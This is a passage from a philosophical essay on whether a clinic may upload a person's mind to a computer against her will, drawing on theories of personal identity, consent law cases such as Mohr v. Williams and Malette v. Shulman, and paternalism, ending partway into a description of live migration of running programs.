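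Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* applies a similar idea to C, a patient with an untreatable illness who has surgeons upload his mind. If C is a human organism, he dies of the illness. If he is a mind, it is unclear whether he survives, because the procedure leaves more than one mind with a claim to be his. The post proposes asking whether what matters persists from C's perspective, and suggests that on some views it does if his memories, preferences and ways of thinking continue. C presumably wanted that. Ana wanted to grow old in her body, so the answer may be different for her. A follower of Parfit could say that she cares about the wrong thing, but it doesn't follow that the clinic may transfer her mind without her consent.

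Olson doubts that uploading preserves what matters. He imagines kidnappers who harmlessly scan his brain, create an upload, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. If relation R were all that mattered, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the upload, even though its suffering would be just as bad. He isn't sure this reaction is reliable. Parfit holds that what matters to someone can't depend on who else exists, so if the upload lacks what matters to Olson while he is alive, destroying his brain wouldn't change that. Anyone who shares Olson's reaction has some reason to think Ana lost a great deal in the scan.

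### The body kept dormant

The theories also differ on what happens to Ana in the other cases. The table includes the case where the clinic halts her brain without damaging it and runs her mind on a computer.

| Theory | Destructive scan | Brain halted but undamaged | Non-destructive copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | Ana moves to the computer. | She moves only if the halted brain doesn't count as a branch. | Taken strictly, Ana ceases to exist. |
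| Closest continuer | Ana moves to the computer. | Unclear. The dormant body may be the closer continuer. | Ana goes home. |
| We are organisms | The clinic kills Ana. | Ana lies unconscious in the clinic. | Ana goes home. |
| Minds are abstract objects | Ana loses one instance and gains another. | One instance of Ana is running and one is halted. | Ana has two running instances. |
| Identity is not what matters | What matters continues in the computer. | What matters continues in the computer and could resume in the brain. | What matters continues in two people. |

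Whether the dormant body shows that a clinic can move Ana without destroying anything depends on the theory of personal identity. Her halted brain still stores her memories and character, much as the brain of someone under deep anaesthesia does, and we don't think anaesthesia makes people leave their bodies. On the closest-continuer theory, Ana may still be in the dormant body, because it has everything the upload has except current mental activity, and it has the biological connection too. If she is, the technician who cremated her body after a transfer she wanted killed her, rather than merely destroying a possession she hoped to use again.

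A defender of the closest-continuer theory can give current mental activity more weight, so that Ana is wherever her thinking goes on. That seems reasonable if her brain will stay off for fifty years, but less so if the staff plan to restart it in an hour. The claim that moving Ana and destroying her body can happen separately is therefore less certain than it looked. It holds if persons go where their mental activity goes. On the organism view, uploading can copy Ana but cannot move her, so it is the copying that can happen separately from the destruction of her body.

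### If the clinic killed her

If Olson is right about what we are, the clinic killed Ana, and "They decided where my mind would run" is not an accurate complaint, because her mind stopped. But Ana refused the procedure itself, meaning the anaesthetic, the scan and the starting of the emulation, and she didn't need to know whether she would survive it to refuse. The clinic overrode that refusal whichever theory of personal identity is true. Her survival affects how large a decision the clinic took from her, because it decided how she would live if she survived, but whether she would live at all if she didn't.

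So Ana has a complaint based on autonomy whether or not she survives, but she can complain of having been moved only if she survives. One could object that this distinction doesn't matter if she dies, because the wrong of killing her already includes any other wrong involved. If a man poisons a woman's tea, nobody counts the fact that she didn't consent to the ingredient as a separate wrong, because adding it was how he killed her.

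This is mostly right about the refusal, since ignoring it is part of what makes killing her so wrong. But the poisoner means to kill, while the clinic's staff may believe that Ana will wake up. An honest and reasonable mistake about survival might partly excuse them for killing her, as an honest mistake about a drug might excuse a doctor. It would not excuse them for ignoring her refusal, because they weren't mistaken about that. Since an excuse removes blame but leaves the wrong, this doesn't prove that they committed two wrongs, only that any account of what they are to blame for must include more than the killing.

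We can test whether Ana has any other complaint by comparing two clinics that both kill her by scanning her brain. One throws the scan away. The other starts the emulation and sends the upload, in a robot body, home to Ana's husband. When we assumed that Ana survives as the upload, starting the emulation made things much better for her. If she is dead, it doesn't help her. It gives a stranger her memories and her place in her marriage, which she had refused to allow while she was alive. Some philosophers deny that anything after a person's death can wrong her, so they will see no difference between the clinics as far as Ana is concerned. Anyone who does see a difference has found a complaint separate from the killing, but it is about copying her rather than moving her.

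### Copying Ana without her consent

A non-destructive copy isolates that complaint. On most theories, Ana goes home in her own body and the clinic has created another person. The strict ban on branching implies that she ceases to exist, because two people are now continuous with her. Olson notes that Martians with good enough scanners could then end his existence in the middle of a sentence without disturbing his body or his train of thought. That is hard to believe, which is more reason to give up the strict ban than to regard every secret scan as a killing.

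Ana's complaint is then about the use of her pattern, much like a novelist's complaint against a publisher who prints her private manuscript without permission. But the clinic has taken more than the publisher did, because the copy includes everything Ana remembers, such as what she thinks of her friends and what her husband told her in confidence.

The remedy is also different. A court could order the publisher to pulp the books, but nobody may destroy the upload, because she is a person with her own interest in living. She can't be expected to forget Ana's secrets either. The clinic could apologise, pay compensation and delete the original scan, but it couldn't make Ana the only person with her past again. Forced copying differs from a harmful operation that surgeons can reverse, because it creates a person whose rights prevent others from undoing it.

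The upload has weaker grounds for complaint about how she came to exist. If she is a new person, the clinic didn't ignore *her* refusal, because she hadn't made one, and it didn't make her worse off, because otherwise she would not have existed. Her complaints are about what happens next, for instance if the clinic leaves her with no legal identity or lets her discover by accident that Ana's husband is living with another woman called Ana. These complaints could easily outweigh Ana's. In another of Olson's examples, criminals secretly scan people in his neighbourhood at night and torture the uploads. Olson would worry about this far less than about a plan to torture him. The uploads would have a much worse grievance than the people who were scanned.

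If minds are abstract objects, the copy is Ana herself, not a new person. She now exists in the computer as well as in her body, much as one novel can be in two libraries. One instance of her therefore lives in a computer, which she had refused. So on this theory, even a copy that leaves her body unchanged infringes her authority over how she is embodied.

### Acting on someone else's answer

The clinic can't find out whether the upload is Ana by asking her. She will say that she is, and she would say so with the same conviction if she were a replica. Olson illustrates the difficulty with two societies that have copies of a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about his work, to spare the man himself. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back. Both would have to follow the same procedure, and they couldn't tell from anything they observed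 afterwards which of them had succeeded.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. Carroll (2009), in *Who Are You?*, reported a poll of 931 philosophers on the teletransporter, in which 36.1% accepted or leaned towards survival, 31.1% towards death, and 32.6% gave some other answer. Brown cites figures from the same period showing that 33.6% favoured a psychological theory of identity, 16.9% a biological one, and 12.2% the view that identity consists in some further fact, such as having the same soul. The teletransporter at least produces a living human body, so someone who thinks the traveller survives may still doubt that someone would survive being uploaded. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, doubts that uploading could move anyone into a computer, whichever theory of what we are is correct.

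The disagreement supports an argument against forced transfer that doesn't depend on knowing whether Ana survives:

1. No available test shows whether a person survives uploading, and informed people disagree about it.
2. To transfer Ana, the clinic has to act on some answer to that question, or on the view that the answer doesn't matter.
3. If it is wrong, Ana loses her life.
4. So if it transfers her against her will, it stakes her life on an answer that she has not accepted and that nobody can show to be correct.

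Transferring Ana puts her existence at risk on several of these theories. Leaving her alone may also impose an answer on her, but it doesn't put her existence at risk on any of them. If she loses a chance of a longer life, it is one she turned down.

A stronger objection is that we often act on disputed answers without everyone's agreement. A government chlorinates the water although some residents believe the chlorine level is poisonous. But it has to choose one level for the whole town, and chemists can test who is right. The clinic, however, could transfer Ana's cousin, who believes he will survive, and leave Ana where she is. The same reasoning counts against a government that bans uploading because it considers uploading to be death.

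Ana has authority over whether to take the risk, but the argument doesn't imply that her opinion affects whether she survives. If the psychological theory is true, she would survive even if she firmly believed she wouldn't. In *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, Bamford and Danaher (2017) complicate this by arguing that personal identity is in large part a social construct. Whether the upload is Ana would then depend partly on whether other people treat her as Ana and keep up their relationships with her. Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far identity is socially constructed, and one of them thinks this view may miss something important about identity. On the stronger version, a clinic that persuaded Ana's neighbours to accept the upload as Ana could help make it true that she had survived. Other people would then help determine both whether she takes the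 risk and how it turns out.

This argument would lose its force if philosophers settled whether a person survives the transfer, but Ana's objection to living in a computer would remain, because it does not depend on doubting that she would survive there.

### Forty years or four hundred

Suppose Ana has 40 years left in her body and would have 400 equally good years as an upload if she survived the transfer. The transfer is no longer strictly harmless, since it might make her much better off or kill her. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to surviving. She can expect 400 × *p* more years if she transfers and 40 if she stays, so transferring gives her more expected years whenever *p* is above 0.1.

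Ana's own credence is 0.2, so by her estimate transfer offers 80 expected years against 40. She still refuses, and most people would think she has the right to refuse. If she does, the clinic can't justify transferring her by pointing out that it used her own figures.

A critic can reply that this shows only that Ana is averse to risk. People don't generally value a gamble by its average outcome. Many would turn down a one-in-five chance of 400 years if the alternative were 40 years for certain, because the first 40 years matter more to them than the next 360. We can represent this by scoring each outcome as the square root of the number of years. Staying scores about 6.3. Transfer scores 20 if she survives, so at a credence of 0.2 its expected score is 4. Staying scores higher, so the clinic has given Ana a worse prospect by her own standards. On this account, we can explain her complaint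 without appealing to a right to decide.

The reply explains the original figures, but we can change them. With the same scoring and the same credence, transfer scores the same as staying if it offers 1,000 years. If it offers 4,000, it scores about 12.6, twice as much as staying. If Ana's refusal mattered only because it reflected her attitude to risk, the clinic could now move her, yet moving her seems no more acceptable than before. The critic can say that Ana must be more averse to risk than the square root implies. But if he adjusts the scoring every time she refuses, he is no longer explaining why her refusal counts.

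Now suppose Ana is certain that she would survive and enjoy all 400 years, but refuses because she thinks a human life should end in old age. Her refusal can't be due to risk aversion. Anyone who thinks the clinic must still leave her alone is giving weight to her authority, not just to her prospects. Someone who thinks a person's good can override such a refusal will disagree, and the figures give him no reason to change his view.

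The clinic has a further difficulty if it relies on averages. A hospital that performs a thousand operations, each with an independent one-in-five chance of success, can expect about 200 successes. But if one theory of identity is true of everyone, a thousand people like Ana would all survive uploading or all die in it. The clinic would produce 400,000 years of life or none, while leaving them alone would produce 40,000. At a credence of 0.2, the average is still 80,000, but no number of patients would bring the actual result close to it.

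### Who would refuse

Some people might turn down 400 good years. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked 128 people, mostly recruited through the online platform Prolific, whether they would upload if their body were dying. Participants first followed the stories of two fictional uploads on a website, told with clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. In all, 38% said they would upload. A sizeable share were unsure, and most did not reject uploading outright. In a 2020 online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter were willing and almost twice as many were not.

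These people were choosing between uploading and death. Ana has 40 years left, so she has much less reason to agree than they did. The samples are too small to show how common refusal is in the general population, and the 2024 study had no control group, so the clips may have influenced the answers. But the surveys do show that some people say they would refuse to upload even if they were dying.

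Doubt about survival was only one of the participants' worries. In the 2024 study, 28% said they would accept existing as a copy. Participants ranked mental abuse or torture first among the drawbacks of uploading and the fear that life would lose its meaning second, ahead of being "just a copy or clone". About a quarter wanted neither immortality nor a fixed extension of life. Some gave religious reasons, and others regarded death as part of nature. One saw "a charm in becoming compost". Proof that uploads survive would not answer that person's objection.

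## Consent, and forced transfer to save a life

The person who saw a charm in becoming compost would turn a clinic down, but others in that study said they would upload. A clinic can transfer such people without wronging them only if their consent is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent is valid when the person has the capacity to decide, has enough information and decides voluntarily. *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* gives a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, with seven elements, which separates deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it. Ana might conclude that uploading would be best for her and still not have authorised anyone to do it.

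### Agreeing to an unknown outcome

Ana can have the capacity to decide even if she doesn't know whether she would survive. She has to understand that she might wake in the computer or never wake again, and be able to weigh both possibilities against what she cares about. Most adults can do this, but a small child can't.

Giving her enough information is harder. A patient can consent to a new operation even if the surgeon has no idea how many patients it will kill, as long as he tells her so. After a hundred operations, surgeons can count the deaths and tell the next patient the odds. After a hundred uploads, the clinic would have a hundred people who say they survived, but they would say so even if they were replicas. The clinic could tell the next volunteer how often memories go missing, but not whether she would survive.

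*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that valid consent requires a person to understand what she is authorising, in addition to being competent and acting voluntarily. But Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if she doesn't understand everything that the person asking ought to disclose. So the clinic should explain the main theories of survival to Ana, but she doesn't have to follow the details. She must understand that the scan will destroy her brain, that the staff will then start an emulation, and that nobody can show whether she will be the person who wakes up.

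The clinic also has to say how good the emulation will be. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a trade-off between a model's performance and the costs of collecting data for the model and running it. If a cheaper emulation would dull Ana's sense of smell, she needs to know that before she agrees.

Staff may have their own opinions about whether a patient would survive the transfer. The Carboncopies Foundation, which is drafting an ethics framework that covers informed consent for patients, believes that an accurate reconstruction of a brain would in principle reproduce the person's mind and her subjective sense of being. A doctor who agrees can tell Ana so. But if he presents this as a medical finding, he misleads her about her survival, which is what she most needs to know about.

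Some volunteers will want to say, "I agree, provided that I survive." Nobody can check whether that condition is met, so if a volunteer doesn't survive, the clinic will have acted without her permission and won't know it. The clinic should ask whether she agrees to the procedure whichever theory of survival is true, and turn her away if she says no.

A dying patient's consent isn't involuntary merely because she feels that she has no choice. People with cancer agree to dangerous operations because the alternative is worse, and we accept their consent. It would be different if somebody used her situation to control her, for instance if a hospital withheld her painkillers until she signed.

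### The first volunteers

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes rules for choosing the first people to upload. Volunteers would have to be between 21 and 65 and prove that they understood every part of the consent form, were of sound mind and were not being coerced. The researchers could not choose their own staff or relatives, who might feel obliged to volunteer. The finalists would live with the research team for as long as the project could afford, partly so that anyone with doubts could drop out, and those selected would receive lifelong support.

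Some of these rules have little to do with consent. Feygin and colleagues borrow the upper age limit from the rules for pilots, because they want a mind in its prime. They also exclude anyone who has had a stroke, has certain psychiatric diagnoses or has been convicted of a violent crime, largely because they fear that a badly chosen upload might harm others. A woman of 80 who has had a stroke may still be able to consent, and if she is dying, she has more to gain from uploading than a healthy 30-year-old.

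The long stay with the team is meant to give volunteers time to think, but it could also put pressure on them, because they spend months among people who hope they will go through with it. The researchers want to protect their staff and relatives from this same sort of pressure.

Feygin and colleagues compare their volunteers to people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project and could not later withdraw their sequences from the public database. An upload would be even harder to withdraw. A volunteer who lives on in her own body might regret the upload, but ethical rules might forbid anyone to switch it off.

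Ana's friends and relatives would lose some privacy too, because the upload would know whatever they had told her. Feygin and colleagues suggest considering whether to extend informed consent to them. If each of them had a veto, anyone who had ever told her a secret could stop her from uploading, which seems far too strong. It would be more reasonable for the clinic to warn them and limit how it uses the information.

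They also ask whether an upload would have to honour a contract it didn't sign. This depends on who the upload is. If she is the volunteer, she did sign it. If she is somebody new, the volunteer could waive her own rights but not those of a person who didn't exist yet. So even if Ana's consent is faultless, her upload may have complaints of her own.

### Two patients who sued

No court has heard a case about uploading. The closest cases concern doctors who skilfully treated unconscious patients without their consent.

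Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear, and agreed to let him operate on it. Once she was under anaesthetic, he examined both ears. He found the right one in better condition than he had expected and the left one in worse, so he operated on the left. She sued him for assault and battery.

In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Brown wrote for the Minnesota Supreme Court that Williams's operation on Mohr was "in every way successful and skilfully performed", although Mohr claimed that it had greatly impaired her hearing. He held that it was still an assault and battery if she hadn't consented and there was no emergency. A patient who agrees to an operation, he wrote, authorises it "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Williams pointed out that Mohr's family doctor had been in the room and had not objected. Brown answered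 that nothing showed this doctor had authority to agree to a different operation. A second trial revealed that the doctor wasn't Mohr's. He had treated her sister, and was there to guard against the effects of the anaesthetic.

The first jury awarded Mohr $14,322.50, which the trial judge set aside as excessive. The second awarded $3,500, but the trial judge gave judgment for Williams, apparently because he thought the evidence proved an emergency. In *Mohr v. Williams*, Lewis (1906) reversed that judgment but allowed Williams to ask for another trial. Brown had said that the sum should take into account the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith, which on his view affect how much a surgeon should pay but not whether he did wrong.

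Georgette Malette's case is closer to Ana's, because she had refused. In June 1979, a car crash in Ontario killed her husband and left her unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in Malette's purse saying that she was one of Jehovah's Witnesses and wanted no blood "under any circumstances". David Shulman, the emergency doctor, knew about the card but gave her transfusions when her condition worsened. When her daughter arrived about three hours later and objected, he refused to stop.

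Malette made a very good recovery and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and with good motives, and that his treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life". He also found that Shulman had committed a battery, and awarded her $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

Shulman's lawyers argued that he had good reason to doubt the card. They said Malette might have left her religion or signed without understanding the risks, and she might have changed her mind if a doctor had told her that she could die. The court regarded this as speculation. It said that with real evidence that the card didn't express her wishes, Shulman could have treated her like any other emergency patient. The lawyers also asked for only nominal damages, since the treatment was good and had worked. The court thought this argument "not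 without force" but let the award stand, because the trial judge had found that Malette suffered mentally and emotionally.

Both cases count against the defences Ana's clinic would probably offer. Its staff were skilful and meant well, and Ana ended up no worse off, but doctors with equally strong or stronger defences still needed consent. Both courts also held that a patient keeps her authority while unconscious.

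Both judgments rest on a right against unwanted interference with the body, so they would cover the needle and the scan but not the move itself, as when an operator migrates an upload from one machine to another. They aren't examples of harmless wrongs either, since Mohr said that she had lost hearing and Malette suffered distress. The request for nominal damages comes closest to Ana's harmless transfer. If Malette had felt no distress, a token sum would have acknowledged that Shulman wronged her without compensating her for a loss.

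In some ways, Ana's complaint is stronger than Malette's. Nobody doubted that Malette would survive a successful transfusion as the same person, and the transfusion didn't change what sort of body she lived in. But the court gave weight to the fact that transfusion was a "procedure well known to the lay public". Uploading isn't well known, so a clinic could more plausibly say that someone who signed a card refusing it didn't know what she was refusing.

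### What she would have said, and what she said earlier

If Malette had carried no card, Shulman could have given her blood without asking. The Ontario Court of Appeal said the law does not require consent in an emergency because it assumes that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want help. According to a legal textbook the court quoted, doctors may treat without consent only if a reasonable person would consent and the particular patient probably would too.

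For a blood transfusion, the two requirements usually lead to the same decision. Reasonable people disagree about uploading, so "what a reasonable person would choose" may in practice mean what the staff would choose. A clinic relying on hypothetical consent therefore has to find out what Ana herself would choose. Her husband may know what she thought when a friend uploaded, and she may have written about uploading.

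Even a very good prediction that someone would consent is not consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict they will later be glad they had. Suppose such an algorithm estimates a 95% chance that Ana would agree to a transfer. That estimate may be the best guide the clinic has if she is unconscious. If she is awake, the staff should ask her, and if she refuses, they should disregard the prediction, because it was only a guess at the answer she has now given.

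The clinic might say that Ana would agree if she thought more clearly or were less attached to her body, but the more it changes her in imagination, the less the answer has to do with her. According to the Encyclopedia, Kant connected respect for people with treating them only in ways they could possibly or rationally consent to, not with what they actually agree to. Almost anyone could rationally accept a longer life. If that were enough, the clinic could justify uploading nearly everyone, including people who refuse.

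An advance directive is better evidence, because the patient wrote it herself. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that a doctor is no freer to ignore instructions given in advance than instructions given at the time. Malette's card was clear, made no exceptions and was plainly written for such an emergency. Directives can also request treatment, so Ana could sign one asking for a transfer if she is ever dying and unable to speak. The clinic would then have her actual consent. If she later refused while still competent, her refusal would replace the directive.

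Directives about uploading may easily fail to anticipate the situation that arises. Suppose Ana wrote thirty years ago that she never wanted "to be kept alive by machines". She was probably thinking of ventilators. Her words also fit uploading, but she may never have considered it. The clinic then has to treat the directive as evidence of what she would have said, rather than simply follow it.

### What the upload says afterwards

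Suppose the clinic transfers Ana against her will, and a year later she says she is glad. How strongly her approval supports the clinic's decision depends on how likely she was to approve even if the decision was wrong.

Let *G* be the claim that the transfer was good for Ana by the values she held when she refused, and suppose *G* has a starting probability of 0.5. If uploads approve 90% of the time when *G* is true and 10% of the time when it is false, Ana's approval raises the probability of *G* to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If this clinic's uploads instead approve 80% of the time when *G* is false, her approval raises it only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. Disapproval would be stronger evidence in that case, since it would lower the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about 0.33.

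A clinic could reach that 80% without anyone lying. Its modellers adjust the emulation until it seems to work properly, and they may take contentment as a sign that it does. Ana also depends on the clinic for her electricity and may be afraid to complain. The unhappiest uploads may say nothing. Sandberg warned in Gizmodo that emulations might be unable to express their wishes or might have lives not worth experiencing. A clinic that could edit minds could produce the approval it wanted, and this worry is even greater with minds designed to agree.

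A harmless transfer does none of this to Ana's mind. But her approval can't show that her transfer was harmless, because a faulty one might produce the same words.

She may also just get used to her new life. This isn't tampering, and her new opinion is as much hers as the old one was, but it doesn't show that she was mistaken when she refused. Someone who moves to Norway for work may come to love the winters, even though he was right that he hated them when he arrived.

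Approval after a transfer also has a different effect from approval before it. On Douglas's account of bodily trespass, valid consent waives the right, so someone who acts on that consent does not infringe the right. Ana had not waived hers when the clinic anaesthetised her. If her approval a year later could cancel the wrong, whether the clinic acted wrongly that day would depend on what she said afterwards. A clinic confident that its patients would later approve could then treat every refusal as consent.

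A person can also be glad about an outcome and object to how it came about. A man whose employer sacks him unfairly may find work he likes much better. He can be glad he lost the old job and still say, correctly, that his employer wronged him. Similarly, Ana can be glad to be an upload and think the clinic had no right to make her one.

The law sometimes lets people authorise an act after it has been done. If an agent buys a house for a client without authority, the client can ratify the purchase, and courts generally treat it as authorised from the start. Ana can't ratify her transfer in the same way, because the client could still reject the purchase, whereas her transfer is over by the time anyone asks her. She can forgive the staff and release the clinic from anything it owes her, but neither gives them the permission they lacked when they anaesthetised her. If the upload is a new person,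 she can't forgive them on Ana's behalf, because the complaint belongs to Ana.

### Unconscious, with no known view

In the cases so far, Ana could have gone on living in her body. Now suppose she is within hours of dying from an untreatable illness, and only a transfer could save her mind. If she survives the transfer, she will be much better off than if the clinic had left her alone. Uncertainty about whether she would survive also counts less against the transfer, since she has only a few hours of life to lose.

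Suppose she is unconscious and nobody knows what she thinks about uploading. She can't decide, and she would die if the staff waited, so two of the textbook's requirements for emergency treatment are met. The textbook also requires that she would probably consent, which is harder to establish. Well under half of the people in the 2024 study said they would upload from a dying body, so the staff can't say that a stranger would probably agree.

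The clinic may transfer her even if the chance that she would agree is below one half, because wrongly letting her die is the worse mistake. If she would have agreed, she loses her whole future and nobody can give it back. Transferring her when she would have refused is also a serious mistake, since it puts her in a life she didn't want, but she can tell the clinic so and ask them to end it. This argument depends on her really being able to leave, and it is much weaker if the rules forbid anyone to switch off an upload.

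The staff may not have to decide at once whether to start the emulation. Brown described the emergency exception as covering treatment that is reasonably necessary to preserve "life or limb". Only preserving Ana's brain is urgent. If the staff can preserve or scan it at the point when she would have died anyway, they can start the emulation months later, after they have talked to her husband and read her letters. An emergency that justifies the scan doesn't automatically justify starting the emulation before then.

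### Refusing because of a mistake

Now suppose Ana refuses because she believes uploading will erase everything she remembers from before she was 20. An early machine did that, but this one doesn't. She is losing consciousness and there is no time to explain.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill says the official should warn the man and let him decide.

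Feinberg built a similar idea into his distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes with a person's self-regarding choice only when it is substantially nonvoluntary, for instance because of ignorance, or when interference is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. A hard paternalist also overrides fully voluntary choices for the person's own good. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. If Ana's refusal rests on a false belief about her memories, a soft paternalist can argue that the clinic isn't overriding a voluntary choice.

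Medical practice is more cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent patient who refuses safe and urgent surgery because of a simple misunderstanding that there is no time to correct, and who will end up moderately disabled as a result. Present practice still forbids doctors to strap him down and operate. Some philosophers think that forcing treatment on him would be legitimate, and the Encyclopedia quotes Feinberg and Julian Savulescu in support of interfering in somewhat similar cases. Others suggest that refusal has to meet a lower standard than consent, so a person's refusal of an intervention in his body can be binding even if he is too badly informed to give valid consent. The trial judge in Malette's case similarly held that the right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on understanding the risks of refusing. The appeal court found it unnecessary to decide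 whether a refusal must be informed.

The bridge is an imperfect model for a transfer. Mill's official holds the man's arm for a moment, and once the man knows the bridge is unsafe he can walk back onto it, whereas the clinic might never be able to reverse what it did to Ana's brain. We also know that the man doesn't want to fall, but Ana might still refuse a transfer after learning that her memories were safe, because she may have had several reasons to refuse and mentioned only one.

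The clinic should therefore be fairly sure that the mistake is the only reason for her refusal. The mistake must also be demonstrable, such as a false belief about memory loss, pain or cost. If Ana refuses because she thinks the upload would be someone else, nobody can show that she is wrong, so soft paternalism doesn't justify forcing the transfer.

### Refusing with full understanding

Suppose instead that Ana knows everything the clinic knows. She is calm and competent, and she says she would rather die in her body than live in a computer. Her refusal is fully voluntary, so anyone who wants to transfer her for her own good has to be a hard paternalist.

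The Ontario Court of Appeal took the opposite view in law. It said that people must be free to make medical choices that fit their own values, however foolish others find them, even at the risk of death. It also stressed that Malette did not wish to die. Her card listed treatments without blood that she would accept. Ana needn't wish to die either. She would gladly take a drug that cured her, but she doesn't accept being kept alive by transfer.

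Some of Malette's fellow believers come close to Ana's original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Jehovah's Witnesses believe their religion requires them to refuse blood, but don't believe a forced transfusion would condemn them to hell or breach their personal integrity. If doctors transfuse such a patient against her will, they save her life and might not ruin it, even by her own standards. The transfusion still clearly breaches the requirement of informed consent.

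A serious argument for transferring Ana anyway is that death would end every choice she could make, while a transfer takes only one choice from her and leaves the others open. If she still objects when she wakes up, she can have the clinic stop the emulation, and she will have lost a few days. Suppose a hundred people refuse, and that if the clinic transferred them all, sixty would come to value their new lives and forty would ask to end them within a month. If the clinic respects all hundred refusals, sixty people lose futures they would have valued, and forty are spared up to a month of unwanted life. By this reasoning, someone who cares about the freedom to choose should want as many people as possible to be alive to exercise it.

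But the transfer removes some choices. Ana wanted never to live in a computer, and that is no longer possible. She also wanted the illness to take its course, and can now die only by asking someone to switch her off. To many people, ending one's life is very different from refusing treatment. If Ana thinks that living as an upload and suicide are both wrong, the clinic has forced her to choose between them, when respecting her refusal would have spared her both.

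The figure of sixty is also less reliable than it looks, because it counts people who approve after the procedure, and the clinic may have influenced their approval. Even if all sixty are sincere, the other forty are different people, who have to live through a month they didn't want and then ask to die so that the sixty can have something they had also refused.

This won't persuade someone who thinks a long life matters more than a decision about how it should end. She can accept that the transfer infringes Ana's right, but reply that it doesn't violate the right because saving a life is sufficient justification. The same reasoning would have allowed Shulman to give the transfusions, and she may accept that too. She and the Ontario court disagree about whether a person's authority over her own life includes the authority to let it end. If it does, the benefit to Ana can't justify overriding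 her, because Ana has already considered that benefit and turned it down. That seems the better view when Ana's refusal is settled and well informed. It is less compelling when she is frightened and undecided, or has changed her mind twice in a few hours.

### Saving many people

People who reject hard paternalism usually still accept that rights can be overridden when other people's lives are at stake. Douglas calls the right against bodily interference "defeasible", and the Ontario Court of Appeal said the state may sometimes require people to undergo medical procedures to eliminate a health threat to the community.

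Large numbers don't always change the argument. Suppose everyone in a town of 10,000 is dying of radiation poisoning and only a transfer can save them. Nine thousand agree and a thousand refuse. The clinic can't justify transferring the thousand because there are so many of them. Each is refusing to let the clinic save his own life, and if that refusal would be decisive for one patient, it is no weaker when his neighbour also refuses.

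The case is different if Ana's refusal would kill other people. Suppose her body carries an infection that will soon spread through the town, and the only way to stop it is to move her mind out and burn the body. If the transfer would leave her safe and no worse off, it is hard to believe that thousands must die because she would rather not live in a computer. Saving even a few lives might be enough to justify the transfer. The clinic would still have to try quarantine or treatment first, since the transfer isn't necessary if either would work.

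Uncertainty about whether Ana would survive the transfer makes this much harder to judge. If the upload is not Ana, the clinic has killed her to save the town, and many people who would move one woman to save ten would not kill her to do it. The staff can't assume she would survive just because that makes their decision easier. They should ask whether they would still do it if they knew she would die.

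The case for a forced transfer is weaker when Ana isn't a threat to anyone and her brain is merely useful. Suppose uploading her would let researchers develop a drug that saves thousands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that respecting refusals that prevent this kind of research is puzzling from a utilitarian standpoint. A utilitarian may see no important difference between a woman who will infect a town and a woman who won't help to cure it. Most people do see one, since they accept quarantine but don't think researchers may conscript patients for risky trials. Even they might allow a harmless transfer if it saved enough lives, but the number would have to be far higher than in the infection case.

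### What the clinic still owes her

An act can infringe someone's rights even when it is justified. In an example of Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. He was right to do it, but he owes the owner compensation. If he had infringed no right of the owner's, it would be hard to explain why he owes payment and not just gratitude.

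If the clinic was right to move Ana out of her infected body, the first thing it owes her is an explanation, as soon as she can understand one. The people who made the decision should tell her that they made it, what they knew and which alternatives they considered, before she works out what happened from her surroundings. Their explanation also gives her a chance to show that they were wrong about the emergency.

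Even if the staff would do the same again, they can apologise for what they did to her without saying that they should have let the town die. They shouldn't ask her to be pleased about it, and they have no right to her forgiveness. The people whose lives she saved owe her something too, even if few of them will ever meet her.

The infection made it necessary to burn her body, so the clinic can't return her to it. The town should share the cost of a new one, since it benefited. Feygin and colleagues proposed lifelong support for people who volunteer to be uploaded, and someone who never volunteered has at least as good a claim to it. If the staff had been able to keep her brain dormant in isolation until the infection cleared, they should have done so and then offered to restart it. In that case, their justification for keeping her in the computer would have ended with the emergency.

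## Minds that already run on computers

Suppose Ana chose to become an upload years ago, and the company that runs her has moved her to another computer after she refused. No brain is involved, so her complaint must be about the move itself, unless the computer, or something running on it, has become her body.

### How a running program changes computers

Data centres already move running programs from one computer to another, often by moving a whole virtual machine, a computer imitated in software with its own operating system. *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that keeps the virtual machine working during almost all of the move.

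The difficulty is that a running program keeps changing its own memory, so a copy is out of date before it is finished. The operator could stop the program first, but copying 512 megabytes would then have kept it out of action for between 8 and 32 seconds on the connections they considered. Their method works like this:

1. The operator reserves space on the second computer.
2. The software copies the whole memory across while the program carries on.
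3. It copies again whatever changed during the first round, then whatever changed during the second, and so on.
4. When further rounds no longer help, it pauses the program and copies the rest, together with the state of the processor.
5. The second computer confirms that it has a complete copy, and the first may then discard the original.
6. The program resumes on the second computer.

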